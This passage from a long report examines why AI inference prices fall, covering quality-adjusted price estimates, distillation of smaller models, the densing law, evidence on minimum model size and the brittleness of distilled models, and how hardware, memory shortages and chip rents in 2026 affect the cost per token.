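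From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their average capability rose by almost one and a half standard deviations in total. At the median value of β, an extra standard deviation of capability went with a price about 75% higher. Valued at each month's going rate, the capability gain was equivalent to a fall in log price of 0.58 a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise leaves a quality-adjusted fall of 0.51 a year.

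These figures are changes in the natural logarithm of price. Zhu's 0.51 therefore means the price falls by a factor of e^0.51, or about 1.7x a year (40%), with a 95% interval from 1.1x to 2.4x. The matched-model index falls by 0.07, or about 1.07x a year, so it misses most of the decline.

The first version of Zhu's paper gave a faster rate of 0.73, or 2.1x a year, over a period that included August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived copies, and this change of source distorted the comparison. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The revised version uses data only through July.

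The revision also weakens the earlier finding that leaving out suspect benchmarks changes the yearly rate by 0.49. The size of the change now depends on how Zhu allows for errors in the capability scores. Two methods give reductions of 0.40 and 0.51, but the method Zhu chose in advance gives only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Across all these choices, the quality-adjusted rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, or 1.4x to 2.4x.

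Even the 1.7x annual rate makes the decline look steadier than it was. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to this period cannot be used to forecast later ones.

### Zhu's withdrawn result on completed tasks

The first version of the paper also reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because the number of tokens used per task was rising as fast as the price per token was falling. Zhu has withdrawn this result. In the revised version, the data are insufficient to determine whether the price per task is rising or falling, and the estimated trend changes direction depending on the length of the window used.

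Zhu's main method fits the hedonic equation to a rolling window of months, keeps the price change between the last two months of each window, and links these changes into an index. This allows β to change over time, but it gives no price changes until the first window is full. The per-task data begin in April 2025, so by July 2026 a 7-month window gives ten monthly changes, the first from September to October 2025. A 13-month window gives only four, the first from March to April 2026.

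The 7-month window gives a rise of 0.79 a year, or more than a doubling in the price of a task. The 13-month window gives a fall of 0.48 a year, or about 1.6x. The two windows cover different months, and converting four monthly changes to an annual rate triples any chance variation in them. A single regression over all 16 months gives a rise of 0.31 a year, with an interval from a 1.8x fall to a 4.3x rise. The intervals for all three estimates include the possibility of no change.

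The main weakness in the data, which longer windows would not fix, is that Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model used per task only in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month, so two-thirds of the per-task observations rest on a count made later than the price. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI's 2026 study identifies as the cheapest at some capability level during the same months, so they cannot be used to confirm or contradict the study's figure of 13x a year.

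Zhu treats a narrower claim as established: the quality-adjusted price per token fell faster than a matched-model index would suggest. This holds for the central estimate under every treatment of measurement error, with or without the suspect benchmarks. The size of the fall remains uncertain, and it is unknown whether the price per task rose or fell.

### Why the estimates disagree

A buyer who looks only for the cheapest adequate model benefits more from falling prices than the market average suggests. Gundlach and colleagues found that restricting the sample to frontier models raises the annual rate of price decline from 3.8x to 5.3x on GPQA Diamond and from 7.0x to 11.7x in mathematics. An average over all models on sale also gives an obscure model as much weight as a popular one. Zhu corrected for this in 2025 for 56 models with known use on one marketplace. Their quality-adjusted price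 fell about 7x over the year when each model counted equally, and about 22x when models were weighted by use. These models are a small and possibly unusual group, but their rates of decline are close to those in the studies of the cheapest model.

However, choosing the cheapest model does not by itself produce a fast decline. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, and that price fell only 1.6x a year. Fourteen models had already passed that level at the start. The studies that found much faster declines mostly start measuring when a single, often expensive model has just set a record.

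Counting tasks instead of tokens should lower the measured rate of price decline whenever newer models use more tokens to reach the same score. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimates are so far below Epoch AI's from 2025, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. To turn a median fall of 50x per token into 13x per task, the number of tokens needed for a fixed score would have to grow almost fourfold every year. Epoch's check on models without long reasoning found a difference of at most twofold. The two Epoch studies also use different benchmarks, models and years, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of token use.

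Changing the measurement period by a few months can affect the estimated rate of decline as much as changing the method. On the mock AIME papers, Gundlach and colleagues found that 10 cents bought about the same performance as a dollar had three months earlier. Annualising that drop gives 10,000x a year, compared with their estimate of about 12x over the whole period. Zhu's quality-adjusted index fell over 2025 as a whole, then stayed flat for seven months.

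Difficulty has a less consistent effect. The price of high scores on GPQA Diamond fell much faster than the price of low scores, but Erol and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. The time since a level was first reached fits more of the evidence, since new levels tend to be expensive at first and lose most of that price early.

The early rates in Epoch's 2026 study and the 31x-a-year decline in the top GPQA Diamond band are therefore a better guide than Zhu's market average to how quickly costs would fall for a system that had just become able to do a human job. But both come from exam questions and puzzles, and the one benchmark here based on real software repairs has too few prices to show whether the same pattern holds for work.

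The table sets these estimates beside the per-token rates from the previous section.

| Study | What is held fixed | Price measured per | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Score of 42 on MMLU | Token | November 2021 to November 2024 | 10x |
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Each of 21 former record scores on six benchmarks | Token | Up to three years, ending February 2025 | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
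| Du | Composite quality score | Token | Early 2023 to late 2025 | About 6x |
| Zhu | Capability, averaged over models on sale | Token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x (1.4x to 2.4x across methods) |
| Zhu | Capability, averaged over models on sale | Task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Direction unknown |
| Erol and colleagues | Success on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 | Correct answer | Published in 2025 | 24.5x and 3.23x |
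| WeirdML analysis | Scores from 5% to 55% | Task | July 2023 to August 2025 | 65x (33x to 146x across regressions) |
| Aider Polyglot analysis | Scores from 5% to 85% | Task | About one year, to mid-2025 | 365x (31x to 3,200x across regressions) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on GPQA Diamond, mock AIME or SWE-bench Verified | Benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3x, 11.7x and 4.7x |
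| Emberson and Roodman, Epoch AI's 2026 study | Score on each of five benchmarks | Task | 2023 to 2026 | 13x (about 75x at first, 4.7x after two years) |

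## Distillation and smaller models

In Appenzeller's comparison, Llama 3.2 3B matched GPT-3 at a thousandth of the price. It has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. A thousandfold fall in price is about ten halvings. If price were proportional to size, the difference in size would account for nearly six of them.

### Why a smaller model costs less to run

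To produce a token, a computer multiplies each parameter in use by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, and a model with 7 billion needs about 14 billion. For a whole answer:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

This rule leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. Prices also depend on the hardware and how busy the provider keeps it, so cutting the arithmetic tenfold may not cut the price exactly tenfold.

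The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use a small share of their parameters for each token. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers contain many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for each token. R1 therefore needs about 74 billion operations per token, compared with about 1.3 trillion if it used every parameter.

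The provider still has to keep all the experts in memory. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open-weight models that includes both designs. The mixture-of-experts version has 3.8 billion active parameters out of 26 billion and takes up 52 gigabytes. The largest ordinary version uses all of its 31 billion parameters for every token and takes up 64 gigabytes. The first needs about an eighth of the arithmetic of the second but four-fifths of the memory. (Storing each parameter less precisely, known as quantization, shrinks both.)

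### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named the method in 2015. They built on the fact that a model's probabilities contain more information than its final answer. *A Cohesive Distillation Architecture for Neural Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that sorts texts by subject. For a text about a husky, the model gives "husky" a high probability, another breed of dog a lower one, "cat" a little, and "car" or "bus" almost nothing. A student trained on these probabilities learns which subjects resemble each other as well as which label is correct.

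Hinton and his colleagues also made the smaller probabilities easier to learn from. A model first computes a raw score z for each option and then converts the scores into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and normally equals 1. At this setting, raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, the same scores become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the less likely options have more influence on the student. After training, developers set T back to 1.

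With a language model, the procedure is:

1. Run the teacher on a large body of text or a set of prompts.
2. Record its probabilities for each next token, or just the answers and reasoning it writes.
3. Run the student on the same text and measure how far its own probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce the difference, and repeat.

*Gemma 2* (2024), the report on an earlier Google family, gives the quantity to reduce in the third step:

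loss = − Σₓ P_T(x | context) × ln P_S(x | context)

P_T and P_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x after the same context, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A student that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. If it matches the teacher exactly, the loss is 0.90, the lowest possible value. The gap of 0.20 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) averages over all positions in the text and uses as its loss. Minimising this divergence produces the same student as minimising the original loss, because the difference between the two depends only on the teacher.

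This version of distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities and works best if both models divide text into the same tokens. A developer who can only buy the teacher's answers can still train the student to reproduce them. In the example, if the teacher happened to write the first word, the student would learn to raise that word's probability but would learn nothing about the other two.

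A student that copies finished text is trained to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. *aiXamine* (2026), a study of model safety and security, describes a second stage that addresses this problem, in which the student writes its own text and learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns at each step. This takes more computation because both models must run throughout.

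### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 and a set of distilled models, which it made by training existing open-weight models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family, on text that R1 generated. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists the distilled Qwen models' scores on two mathematics tests.

| Model | Active parameters | Arithmetic per token, relative to R1 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
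|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 100% | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 86% | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 38% | 69.7% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 19% | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 4% | 28.9% | 83.9% |

The largest student saves little arithmetic because it uses all its parameters for every token, while R1, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some. It does save memory, since it has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters. The 7B student needs four-fifths less arithmetic per token than R1 and scores less than five points below it on MATH-500, but 24 points below it on the harder AIME. How much distillation lowers the cost of running a model at "R1's level" therefore depends on which test defines the level, as it did for GPT-4.

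If the 7B student generated as many tokens as R1, it would use about 27% as much arithmetic per correct AIME answer. The 1.5B student would use 11% as much, but it might never solve the hardest problems, even with unlimited attempts.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested these students alongside the models they came from. The 7B student scored 52.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the Qwen base model of the same size and 15.7% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. All three models used the same amount of computation per token, so the student gave two to three times as many correct answers at no extra cost per token, though its answers were probably longer.

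Distillation also worked better than training a small model to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained to copy R1's reasoning scored 72.6%. A small model could therefore reach the higher score, but it was much easier to get it there by training it on a large model's reasoning.

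Distillation cannot make the first system at a new level cheap, because it needs that system as the teacher. But it can shorten the wait for a cheap one to almost nothing. DeepSeek released its distilled models at the same time as R1, and a company that kept its best model private could distil it before anyone outside knew the level had been reached. A competitor that trains a model on R1's reasoning outputs doesn't have to repeat the work of adding reasoning to DeepSeek's existing base model, which took about 147,000 hours of chip time, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour.

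A student can also improve after distillation. Another group gave the 7B student further reinforcement learning and raised its AIME score from 55.5% to 69.8%, about the same as the 14B student's. The table shows scores after one round of distillation, so they are not upper limits for models of each size.

Small student models often learn less from very strong teachers than from weaker ones, because they cannot follow the stronger teachers' reasoning. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) trains the teacher to reason in a way that suits the student while keeping its answers correct. In tests with Qwen and Gemma models on four reasoning benchmarks, the students did better than with ordinary distillation. The method also did better than dropping the hardest tenth of the examples or using a middle-sized model between teacher and student.

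Developers often do not disclose distillation, so it is hard to know how much of the market's price fall comes from it. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for traces of it by asking 201 models about obscure facts and checking how often two models gave the same wrong answer. Models from different companies almost never did, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of its errors with each of four models from other companies. Li takes this as a sign of heavy training on those models' output. Many of these comparisons involve few shared errors, and outsiders cannot confirm a closed model's training history.

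### Training for longer and reasoning in fewer tokens

A developer can also improve a small model by training it on more text. For a fixed amount of training computation, the usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but that rule minimises only the cost of training. If a great many people will use the model, making it smaller and training it for longer is cheaper overall.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, compared with two for running the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, performs as well as one half the size trained on three times as much text (the exact trade-off varies). Training the large model takes 6ND operations, and training the small one takes 6 × N/2 × 3D, or 9ND. The small model therefore takes 3ND more operations to train but saves N operations on every token it processes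 afterwards, so it uses less computation overall once it has processed more than 3D tokens. If D is 5 trillion, that threshold is 15 trillion tokens. The Goldman Sachs forecast mentioned earlier implies that the world was already using about 5 quadrillion tokens a month, so a popular model would reach the threshold quickly.

Developers now train small models on much more data than they used to. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens in early 2023 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion a year later. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than ninety times the rule of thumb of about 20.

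The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Developers can train a reasoning model to reach the answer in fewer steps, for instance by rewarding short correct answers more than long ones. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much.

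### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest have tried to measure how quickly models pack more ability into each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. Density is this count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that matches the score of a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

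To find the effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained a series of small reference models. They first fitted an equation for how well a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, given its size and the amount of training text:

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

L is the loss (a measure of prediction error), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A second, S-shaped curve converts this loss into a benchmark score. Running both steps backwards from a model's score, with D fixed at one trillion tokens, gives the model's effective size.

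"Densing Law of LLMs" measures a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The paper covers 29 open-weight models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The first Llama models had densities below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density at each date doubled roughly every 3.3 months. In one example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched or beat Mistral 7B four months after Mistral 7B was released, with about 35% of the parameters.

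The "Densing Law" study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The published version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and estimates that capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11x a year.

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of this to larger and cleaner training sets. Distillation did surprisingly poorly when they compared several compressed models with the larger originals. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original. Llama 3.2 3B, the cheap model in Appenzeller's comparison, came from Llama 3.1 8B by distillation and pruning, which removes less important parts of a network. It kept about 38% of the parameters but a smaller share of the effective size. Xiao and colleagues suspect that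 such models had too little training after compression. They tested only base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to reason, so their results do not include gains like those of the R1 students.

The law is an imperfect guide to running cost because it counts a model's parameters but not the tokens it writes, a limitation that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge and propose to correct in future work. It also covers only the best model at each date and relies on public benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training data of newer models.

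Li's more basic objection is that a model has to store facts, such as the year a museum opened, because it cannot work them out by reasoning. Experiments suggest that models store only two to four bits of such information per parameter. Li tested 100 open-weight models with known release dates on about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. If knowledge per parameter had grown at the rate of the densing law, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while scores on GPQA Diamond at a fixed size rose by about two points a month.

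Li concludes that reasoning ability can be compressed into smaller models but factual knowledge cannot. Tuning models to well-known benchmarks would produce a similar pattern, though, because developers don't tune them to questions about obscure museums. Benchmark training could explain some of the two points a month, but the difference is so large that it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Gemma 4 fits Li's division fairly well. Google DeepMind reports that its smallest version, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the previous generation. The small model does better on competition mathematics (37.5% versus 20.8%) and worse on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects (60.0% versus 67.6%). But Gemma 4, unlike Gemma 3, has a thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. If the small model wrote twelve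 times as many tokens, it would need about as much arithmetic per answer as the larger one.

### Catching up with less training

Another estimate often appears beside these, but it concerns training rather than inference. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, measured how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls after some model first reaches it. He called this catch-up algorithmic progress. For models from 2023 to 2025, he found a fall of 16x or 60x a year, depending on how he averaged across levels. A well-known earlier estimate, which covered only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, was 3x a year.

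The method resembles Epoch's price lines, but it uses training computation instead of price. Like those lines, it is sensitive to single models, and the rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The MIRI researcher's overall judgment was 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x. He counted the computation that went into each new model but not into any teacher model it learned from.

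Training computation can fall while the running cost stays the same or even rises. Training computation depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A developer who halves the text but keeps the model the same size halves the training cost, while each token costs as much to produce as before. Training a small model for longer raises the training cost without changing the cost per token.

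In one of his own comparisons, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on benchmarks with a tenth of the training computation. It has 3 billion active parameters instead of 72 billion, so it needs about a twenty-fourth of the arithmetic per token. Yet it cost more to use, because providers charged a similar price per token and it generated far more tokens. The estimate of 16x to 60x is therefore good evidence about how many developers could afford to build a model at an existing level, but weak evidence about what the model would cost to run.

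### Is there a minimum size?

Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size probably cannot have strong general agentic ability, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. It cites no experiment for this. Such a minimum size would limit how far shrinking models can reduce running costs.

The loss equation gives one reason to expect some limit. As the amount of training text D grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first depends only on model size and does not change. For any given training recipe, a small model therefore has a minimum loss that more text cannot reduce. A better recipe can move this limit by changing the constants.

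Storage sets a firmer limit. At two to four bits per parameter, a model with 2.3 billion parameters can hold roughly half a gigabyte to a gigabyte of facts. A mixture-of-experts design eases this limit because it can store facts in experts that are idle most of the time. Li found that total parameters predicted a model's factual knowledge better than active parameters did. Search also helps. It raised the score of Gemma 4's mixture-of-experts version on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, from 8.7% to 17.2%, though the larger 31B version scored 19.5% without search.

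Few experiments have directly tested for a minimum model size. *Stratos* (2025), which describes an automated system for distilling models to a customer's requirements, found that students with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters missed its target accuracy in mathematics even after distillation. But it used only 10,000 training examples, and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did well on a harder test, so the *Stratos* students may only have needed more training.

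Gemma 4 provides better evidence, because Google DeepMind tested five model sizes from the same generation on both exams and agentic tasks. Tau2 tests the model as a customer-service agent, and Terminal-Bench Hard tests it on difficult command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | 31B | 26B, with 3.8B active | 12B | 4.5B | 2.3B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
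| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| Tau2, retail | 86.4 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 34.6 | 6.6 |
| Tau2, telecom | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The smallest model scores 70% as high as the largest on MMLU-Pro but only 8% as high on Terminal-Bench Hard. The mixture-of-experts model uses an eighth of the largest model's arithmetic and scores within three points of it on both exams, but it solves well under half as many command-line tasks. Someone who judged it by exam scores would badly overestimate how cheaply it could replace the largest model in agentic work.

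These results do not prove that agentic ability disappears below some size. Terminal-Bench Hard is difficult for every model in the table, and scores on difficult tests of any kind drop steeply as models shrink. The 12B model scores half as high as the largest model on Terminal-Bench Hard, but only 27% as high on Humanity's Last Exam, which in its basic form needs no tools.

Long tasks would also magnify a modest difference in reliability. If a task takes 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of tasks, while a smaller model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8%. The smaller model can look incapable of the task when it is only somewhat less reliable at each step.

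The last column of the table is the best evidence against a fixed minimum model size. Gemma 3 27B could do almost none of the Tau2 retail tasks, but one generation later, a model with a sixth of its parameters did two-thirds of them. The older model's failure therefore did not show that 27 billion parameters were too few. There may still be a minimum size for work as broad as a human job, but current results put it no higher than the sizes at which developers have already failed, and later models have overcome some of those failures.

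### Distilled models on unfamiliar problems

Epoch AI also suspects that heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. There is more experimental evidence on this point, mostly about models distilled from R1 and similar models.

AIME 2025 is one check on the students' scores, because the exam took place after DeepSeek had released them and they could not have trained on it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that the 7B student scored 52.3% on the 2024 exam and 39.0% on the 2025 exam, with a margin of error of about six points on each. But its Qwen base model fell from 20.7% to 8.7%, a proportionally larger drop. The 2025 exam may have been harder, or the 2024 exam may have leaked into Qwen's training data. Either way, the student's lower score is not evidence against distillation in particular.

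*OpenThoughts* (2025) used an easier and more revealing test. It gave models several versions of a simple word problem with different details but the same structure and kind of solution, so someone who can solve one version can solve them all. The distilled reasoning models did well on some versions and badly on others. Distilled models with around 32 billion parameters still scored much higher on average than the largest models without reasoning training, so distillation had made them more capable overall but left them unreliable.

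Teachers with similar scores can produce students with different weaknesses. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted misleading steps into a model's reasoning and measured how often it recovered. At both 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, students of three different teachers scored similarly on MATH-500, but the students of one teacher recovered less often. That teacher had the same weakness, and its students inherited it even though they were trained only on its correct solutions.

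Other studies compare students with their teachers or with similar models that had no distillation. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely the difficulty of problems for models matched their difficulty for people. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its students, and 0.53 for the students' base models before distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) asked distilled reasoning models about events after their training data ended. The models declined to answer only about 8% of the time and otherwise gave answers they had no way of knowing.

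*aiXamine* attributes the brittleness to the missing second stage of training. R1's students only copied finished text, it argues, and so became overconfident in each next token, which lets a small change in the question cause a large change in the answer. The argument is theoretical. If it is right, the brittleness comes from one cheap form of distillation, and better training could fix it. Gemma 4 31B is among the top four models in the same study's overall ranking for safety, security and privacy, alongside much larger closed models, so a model of moderate size need not be fragile.

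Brittleness reduces an employer's saving from a smaller model but may not eliminate it. If the large model costs $1 per task and the student costs 10 cents but fails on one in five unfamiliar tasks, a person has to find and repair those failures. At $5 per repair, this would add an average of $1 per unfamiliar task, making the student more expensive on those tasks, assuming the large model rarely failed. At 50 cents per repair, the student would still cost only a fifth as much as the large model.

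## Hardware, serving software and profit margins

A provider can make a given model cheaper to run by paying less for its hardware or by getting more tokens out of it. The cost of a token is:

cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware / tokens produced per hour

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second. That is 7.2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.42. Software that doubled the output would lower the cost to $0.21. At the original speed, leaving the chip idle half the time would raise the cost to $0.83, because the provider pays for the idle hours too.

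A rental price of $3 an hour is realistic for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for actual rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. S&P Global Energy now publishes daily chip rental prices both per hour and per million output tokens.

For a provider that owns its chips, most of the hourly cost comes from buying and housing them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its yearly operating expenses at $0.9 billion. Much of the hardware cost is the chip designer's profit. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it kept about 75 cents of every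 dollar in sales after the direct cost of its products.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. To get this estimate, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation.

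Chip performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which delivered only 23% more than those bought in 2023.

Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin. A company that designs its own chips avoids much of that margin.

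Performance per watt has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centre power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that performance per watt grew roughly 1.3x a year. Epoch AI also found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025 while their power needs doubled each year, a similar gain of 1.25x a year per watt. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, so efficiency matters most where the power supply limits how many chips a site can run.

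### Why memory limits token generation

Peak performance measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, but generating text often leaves much of that capacity unused. For each new token, the hardware has to move the model's parameters from memory to the processors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long that transfer takes for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

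The model occupies 500 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If the rack is serving 100 users, each read produces one token per user. The arithmetic for those 100 tokens takes about a twentieth as long, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

Unlike writing an answer, reading a prompt lets the model process all the input tokens in parallel. It can use the parameters for thousands of tokens each time it reads them from memory, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Providers therefore process prompts for one group of requests while writing answers for another, which keeps both the memory and the processors busy.

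Real hardware falls short of these figures. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and estimated that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The memory figure also reflects time spent sending data between chips.

Because inference depends heavily on memory, arithmetic performance understates how quickly hardware is improving for inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6x.

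### The memory shortage and chip rents in 2026

Newer chips carry more memory, and memory has become their most expensive part. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Both figures are uncertain, with ranges as wide as 42% to 62% for the first and 54% to 73% for the second. As Epoch AI notes, they exclude networking, cooling, buildings and other data centre costs, so memory's share of the cost per token is much lower.

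The fast memory used in AI chips comes from three suppliers, all effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) says the shortage is expected to last through 2027. The shortage has spread to ordinary computer memory because manufacturers moved production to memory for AI chips. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) cites an estimate that ordinary memory prices rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025.

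By early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some data centre operators then delayed or abandoned projects, which left fewer chips to rent as demand grew.

Rents therefore rose even for old chips, which normally lose value as better ones appear. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites a lower estimate from Chinese media. Between January and October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

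GPU rental prices showed some signs of easing in late November. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reported that SpaceX, a large owner of chips, had cut its rates by up to 35%. But in the same week, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) still put the B200 at $9.52 an hour.

Meanwhile, tokens became cheaper. Observer reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. If rents and margins stayed constant, a provider would have to produce about 2.5 times as many tokens per hour of hardware to match that fall, and more if rents rose.

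*The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The average price that American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. Part of this fall probably came from buyers switching models, since the share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Switching can lower the average even if no provider changes a price.

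### Getting more tokens from the same chips

Batching means serving many users at once, so that each reading of the model's parameters produces a token for all of them. In Epoch AI's calculation, while memory is the limit, the time a rack needs to write 1,000 tokens for each of B users is

time in milliseconds ≈ 869 + 0.5B

The fixed 869 milliseconds is almost entirely the time needed to read the parameters a thousand times. The other term is mostly the time needed to read each user's earlier text. Going from 100 users to 870 raises the rack's output sixfold, from about 109,000 tokens a second to about 667,000, while each user's answer arrives only about 30% more slowly. Beyond 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, so adding users only makes everyone wait longer.

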